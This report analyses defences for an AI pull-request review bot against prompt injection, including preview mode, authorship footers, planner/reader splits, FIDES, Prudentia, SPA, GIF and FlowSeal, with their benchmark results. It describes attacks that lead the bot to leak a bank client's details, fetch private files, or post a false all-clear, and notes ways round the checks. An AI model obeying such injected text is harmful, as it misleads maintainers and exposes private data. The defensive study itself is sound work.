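In preview mode, which GitHub calls staged mode, the software runs the whole process but writes nothing to the repository's discussions. It produces a summary with the full text of each comment it would have posted. The specification lists this among its protections against prompt injection, because a person can inspect the output before it takes effect.

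Preview mode is better suited to testing a workflow than to approving individual comments. The specification has instructions for turning it on, checking the results and then turning it off, but not for approving a preview and posting that exact text. If the company ran the bot again to post a comment it liked, the model might write something different.

If the company ran the bot in preview mode on 200 old pull requests and spent five minutes on each result, the trial would take about 17 hours. The company would learn whether the bot tends to mention private details without prompting, and how often its reviews are wrong. It would learn little about attacks unless it included some in the trial, and an attacker can wait until the trial ends.

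The company should also check who can open the previews. Outsiders can normally read workflow results on a public repository, so a preview that contains a customer's name might leak it even if the bot never posts a comment. Running the trial in a private copy of the project would be safer.

### Notices of AI authorship

By default, the software adds a footer to each comment thatixdentifies it as AI-generated, names the workflow, links to the run and can identify the pull request that started the run. The write job adds the footer after the agent has finished, so an injection can't make the model omit it. An operator can turn the footer off, but the specification advises against this.

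The footer takes maintainers almost no time to read. It stops them from mistaking the comment for a colleague's opinion, and they can start investigating from the link if they suspect an attack. Reading through the linked run could take several minutes, so few people would do it for a comment that looks normal.

The notice is also the same on every comment, so it can't help a maintainer tell an accurate review from a manipulated one, and people may stop noticing it after a few weeks. It identifies the text as AI-written, but a maintainer would also benefit from knowing whose text the AI had read.

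The company could add that information, because GitHub's gateway already logs the agent's requests. Software could use those logs to list the accounts whose pull requests, issues and comments the bot had read. For the false all-clear, the footer might list a description and a linked issue as the bot's sources, and note that the person who proposed the change wrote both. A maintainer could then check the claims in those two texts first.

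## Separating and labelling untrusted text, and what it costs

Every check on a finished comment comes after a model has read the stranger's text and responded to it. Some designs act earlier by keeping that text away from the model that chooses the bot's actions, and they track which outputs depend on it.

### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the operator's instructions and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The reader handles that text, has no tools and can only return an answer. Ordinary software passes material between them, storing it under names that the planner can use without seeing the contents.

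A code review would go like this:

1. The planner asks for the pull request. The software stores the title, description and code change, and gives the planner only the names `title`, `description` and `diff`.
2. The planner asks the reader to review `diff`, using `description` as background.
3. The software stores the reader's answer as `review`.
4. The planner calls the comment tool with `review` as the text, and the software fills in the words and posts them.

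If the description contains an instruction to open a private file, only the reader receives it, and the reader can't open files. This would have helped against GitLost, where the agent fetched a private README because a stranger requested it in an issue.

The design protects the bot's choice of actions, but it doesn't ensure that what the reader writes is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of three emails sent as a Slack message. One of the emails could make the reader return an empty summary, and the planner would send it, even though every tool call was the one the user wanted. The false all-clear happens the same way. The contributor's explanation for the missing permission check misleads the reader, so `review` contains the wrong verdict, and the planner posts it on the correct pull request.

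Restricting the reader to "yes" or "no" doesn't solve this, because the attacker can still make the answer wrong, as in the earlier hotel example.

The planner's isolation also makes some work harder. A good reviewer decides what to open next based on what it has just read. If a contributor claims that a check has moved to another file, the planner can't determine which file to open because it has no access to the claim. It could have the reader pick one from a list of the repository's files. With 500 files, each choice carries at most log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, which is too little for an instruction but enough to send the bot to the wrong file.

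### How FIDES checks each call

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines the two models with labels for secrecy and trust:

1. A tool returns data with a label on each field. For a pull request, the number assigned by the hosting site could be trusted, while the title and description would be untrusted.
2. The software compares each field's label with the label of everything the planner has seen so far. If the field would make the planner's context less trusted or more secret, the software stores it as a hidden variable. Otherwise the planner sees it directly.
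3. The planner can send hidden variables to the reader with a question and a required type of answer, such as true or false, one item from a list, or free text. The answer becomes a new hidden variable, which inherits the labels of the planner's context and of every variable the reader received.
4. The planner can also open a hidden variable. The contents then enter its context, which keeps their label for the rest of the run.
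5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels on the call with the policy for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the code blocks it and tells the planner, which can try something else.

The label also records the answer's type, so a policy can let the planner act on an untrusted true-or-false answer but not on untrusted free text.

The confidentiality policy, described earlier, lets data out only if every recipient may read it. For data d and recipients R, this is

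R ⊆ readers(d)

A public comment that inherits the label of the server's configuration fails this check, whether or not it mentions Halden Bank.

In the FIDES algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, the code that runs the tools performs this check. No model takes part, so an attacker can't persuade one to make an exception. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* claims that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model, which contradicts the published algorithm.

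### Tasks lost to the checks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo against an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. The table shows the number of successful attacks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The shares are simple averages over the benchmark's four environments. The model o1, also from OpenAI, reasons at length before it answers.

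| Agent | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50.0% | 60.8% |

In the reported tests, FIDES had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than an ordinary agent under the same policy checks with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with o1. Compared with an unprotected agent, its rate was 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

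The zeros don't count attacks that only change the agent's text. They also depend on unusually good labels, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it and so couldn't miss a place where an attacker might write. A company has to find those places itself. The tested version also didn't force the reader's answers into the required type, so the results don't show how much that restriction helps.

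Many of the lost tasks required the agent to act on something it had read. Some banking tasks, for example, require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is what a policy against prompt injection is supposed to prevent. The planner needs tool results before it can decide what to do in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of tasks in the office environment.

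An agent can complete some of these tasks by asking a person to approve a blocked call. Kolluri and colleagues built the agent Prudentia on top of FIDES to reduce these requests. Prudentia's planner has access to each tool's policy and the label of its own context. Before opening a hidden variable, it must give a reason for needing the contents and list the calls it plans to make next, which makes it less likely to open one unnecessarily.

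On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks for approval before every consequential action. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

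These figures count approvals only for tasks that the agent completed. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that a person would approve the harmless calls and stop the attacks. Fewer requests should help people stay careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where it blocked every attack and needed no approvals. One of WASP's two user tasks is to post a comment, which the agent can do without reading what strangers have written on the page. The review bot also posts comments, but its reviews have to depend on the stranger's pull request.

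### What the rules can do for a review comment

A label depends on everything the bot read, even what it didn't use. Suppose the bot opens the server's configuration for each of 100 pull requests but uses it in only 5 comments. The confidentiality policy blocks all 100 comments, although 95 of them reveal nothing private. This over-labelling also affects trust labels. In AgentDojo's Slack environment, policy checks cut the share of tasks an ordinary agent completed with GPT-4o from 93.3% to 20.0%.

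Hidden variables can reduce over-labelling for private data, because each one has its own label. The company's planner could ask the reader two separate questions:

- For the first, the reader receives only the pull request and public code. Its answer is public, so the bot can post it.
- For the second, the reader also receives the server's configuration. Its answer is private, so the bot sends it to a page that only maintainers can open.

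All 100 contributors would get a comment, and the warning about Halden Bank would stay inside the company. This arrangement works only if the private file never enters the planner's context, because FIDES adds that context's label to every later answer. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES hid untrusted data but not private data, so the company would have to hide both.

The company also has to choose the right policy for the comment tool. In the tests, Costa and colleagues used a permissive policy for sending messages, which allows a call if the recipients may read the data or if the decision to send came from a trusted context. This makes sense when a user deliberately asks an assistant to send a confidential report to someone outside the firm.

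The permissive policy would be a mistake for the review bot. The bot's instructions tell it to comment on every pull request, so the decision to comment always comes from a trusted context as long as the planner opens no untrusted variables. The policy would therefore allow the remark about Halden Bank. The company needs a policy that blocks any comment containing data the public isn't allowed to read, whoever decided to post it.

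No policy can make the bot's comment trustworthy, because a useful review has to depend on the pull request, which is untrusted. The company has to block the comment, ask a person to vouch for it, or post it marked as untrusted. If the company blocks such comments, the bot never posts a review, and a person can't vouch for the verdict without reviewing the code themselves. Most projects are therefore left with posting the comment marked as untrusted.

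FIDES wouldn't add one by default. For most actions in the tests, it checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted, but ignored the trust labels on the text being sent. The company's software could use the label to add a line such as:

> This review relies on the contributor's own description, which no maintainer has checked.

### Labels on the bot's notes

If the bot keeps notes between reviews, it has to keep their labels for as long as it keeps the notes. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and is asked on Tuesday to pay it. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the agent can pay the attacker without following a malicious instruction.

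SPA makes a complete plan for each request before it runs any tools. Ordinary software then checks the labels at every step and blocks the whole plan if any tool call breaks the rules. SPA also labels decisions, so a step that runs only when an untrusted answer is "yes" counts as untrusted itself. In FIDES, the planner has to open the answer to act on it, so its later calls inherit the untrusted label too.

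SPA stores each result with its label. Later planners see a description of the result but not its contents. When a plan uses the result, the software restores the original label. Having the reader summarise the result doesn't make it any more trusted.

In the earlier example, a stranger's pull request made the bot record on Monday that the server performs all permission checks. Under SPA that note would still be untrusted on Thursday, so the software wouldn't use it for any decision that requires trusted data. But the reader could still receive the note, rely on it and write a comment giving a false all-clear. That comment would be labelled untrusted, as it would have been without the note.

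Girrens and Wang tested SPA with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano on AgentDojo, and on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task over several requests.

| Test | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, with label checks | Attack success, no label checks | Attack success, with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests per task | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

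Making the plan first had already stopped nearly all the attacks. On the original benchmark, the label checks stopped 4 more of the 949 attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. That looks like a poor trade, although the test probably understates the checks' value because the attack mainly tries to insert instructions. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it barely tests harmful data stored in memory, such as the account number on the invoice.

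### Estimating influence instead of assuming it

Another way to reduce over-labelling is to measure how much each part of the input affected the output. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) does this by examining the model's internals.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers. The method estimates how much the model's next token would depend on slight changes to the numbers for one passage. Let U be a small random change to the passage, τ its variance, and Y the next token. The quantity of interest is I(U; Y), the number of bits that Y reveals about U. It is too expensive to compute exactly, so Štorek and colleagues calculate an estimate, G(τ), and prove that

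I(U; Y) ≤ G(τ) + o(τ) as τ → 0

where o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as the changes get smaller. The estimate therefore doesn't understate the influence of very small changes around one particular prompt, provided that the model behaves smoothly there. They also checked the proof by computer.

In the main example, an agent screens job applicants, and one CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate. The instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's hiring criteria 27 bits, and the remaining neutral text 16 bits. Software could flag this recommendation because the applicant's text contributed more to it than the employer's criteria did.

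For the review bot, such estimates could show that a comment about spelling barely depended on the server's configuration, even though the bot had opened it. They could also show maintainers that an all-clear depended more on the contributor's description than on the code. But a high estimate doesn't necessarily mean there was an attack, since a good review should depend heavily on the contributor's code. Also, replacing an honest description with a false one changes whole sentences, which is far outside the range the proof covers.

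Štorek and colleagues report that the method caught nearly all the attacks and leaks in three benchmarks. This measure, recall, doesn't count false alarms, so they also tried having a small model check the flagged text. The combination matched or beat GPT-5.5 on a score that counts both misses and false alarms, at less than 1/81 of the cost.

The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies usually don't have when they rent a model. Štorek and colleagues found that estimates from a small open model carried over to models up to 200 times larger. But the proof then applies to the small model, not to the one that wrote the comment.

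### A model that decides on release

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* keeps the broad labels but lets a second model make exceptions. Its system, FlowSeal, has a list of protected records and tracks which ones the agent has read. Ordinary software intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the destination isn't already approved or banned, the software sends the relevant records and the proposed text to the second model, which must output "safe" or "blocked".

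The separate model isn't given the conversation, so a requester can't mislead it with a story about why the agent should share something. It also has the private records. GitHub's second model might classify "40 requests a minute" as a harmless technical detail, but a model with Halden Bank's entry in the server's configuration has a good chance of recognising the figure.

With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked in simulated tests, depending on the attack. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence. The default agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2. In a smaller trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage under one attack was 34.7% with an earlier defence and zero with FlowSeal.

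The formal guarantee doesn't cover cases where the separate model wrongly answers "safe". The threat model also excludes prompt injection, so the tests cover people who ask for private data under a pretext, but not strangers who take control of the agent. In the running example, a stranger who controls the comment also controls part of what the separate model reads, and could try to mislead it too. FlowSeal wouldn't stop the false all-clear either, because the all-clear contains nothing from a protected record.

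### Exact rules or estimates

An exact rule gives the same answer on an attacker's hundredth attempt as on the first. This matters because attackers can keep revising their text, as the experiments on framing showed. Kolluri and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past more than a dozen defences that rely on a model's judgement.

An exact rule still depends on correct labels. If a developer copies customer records into a folder labelled public, the software will let the bot publish them every time. Exact rules also block many harmless comments, and a team that loses too many reviews this way may turn the checks off.

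Estimating a comment's influence, or having a model decide whether to release it, lets through more of the useful comments. But with estimates someone has to set a limit on influence, and a model will sometimes decide wrongly. An attacker can search for a comment that falls just below the limit or that the model misjudges.

The company would do best to use exact rules for private data, because it can't take back a secret once the bot has published it. Hidden variables would limit how many harmless comments it loses. Estimates suit the verdict better, because maintainers can still correct a mistake before they merge. The estimates could show which passages most influenced a review, so that maintainers know which claims to check first.

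The systems in the table below used different models, tasks and policies, so completion figures can't be compared across rows.

| System | What it guarantees | Assumptions | Tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, by Costa and colleagues | No tool call runs if its labels break the policy | Correct labels and policies; trusted user and tools | AgentDojo: 50.0% with GPT-4o (84.3% unprotected); 60.8% with o1 (84.0% unprotected) |
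| Prudentia, by Kolluri and colleagues | The same, unless a person approves an exception | As for FIDES; the person recognises attacks | AgentDojo with o3-mini and no approvals: 59.1% (50.1% for FIDES) |
| SPA, by Girrens and Wang | No plan runs if a tool call breaks the label rules, including calls that use stored results | Correct labels and policies; trusted user requests | AgentDojo with gpt-5.4-nano: 29.0% (53.0% without label checks) |
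| GIF, by Štorek and colleagues | The estimate doesn't understate the influence of very small changes to a passage | Smooth behaviour around one fixed prompt | Tested as a detector, with near-perfect recall |
| FlowSeal, in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* | No protected record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model makes a mistake | A complete list of protected records; no prompt injection | Its own set of ordinary tasks: 72.4% (75.9% for the best competing defence) |
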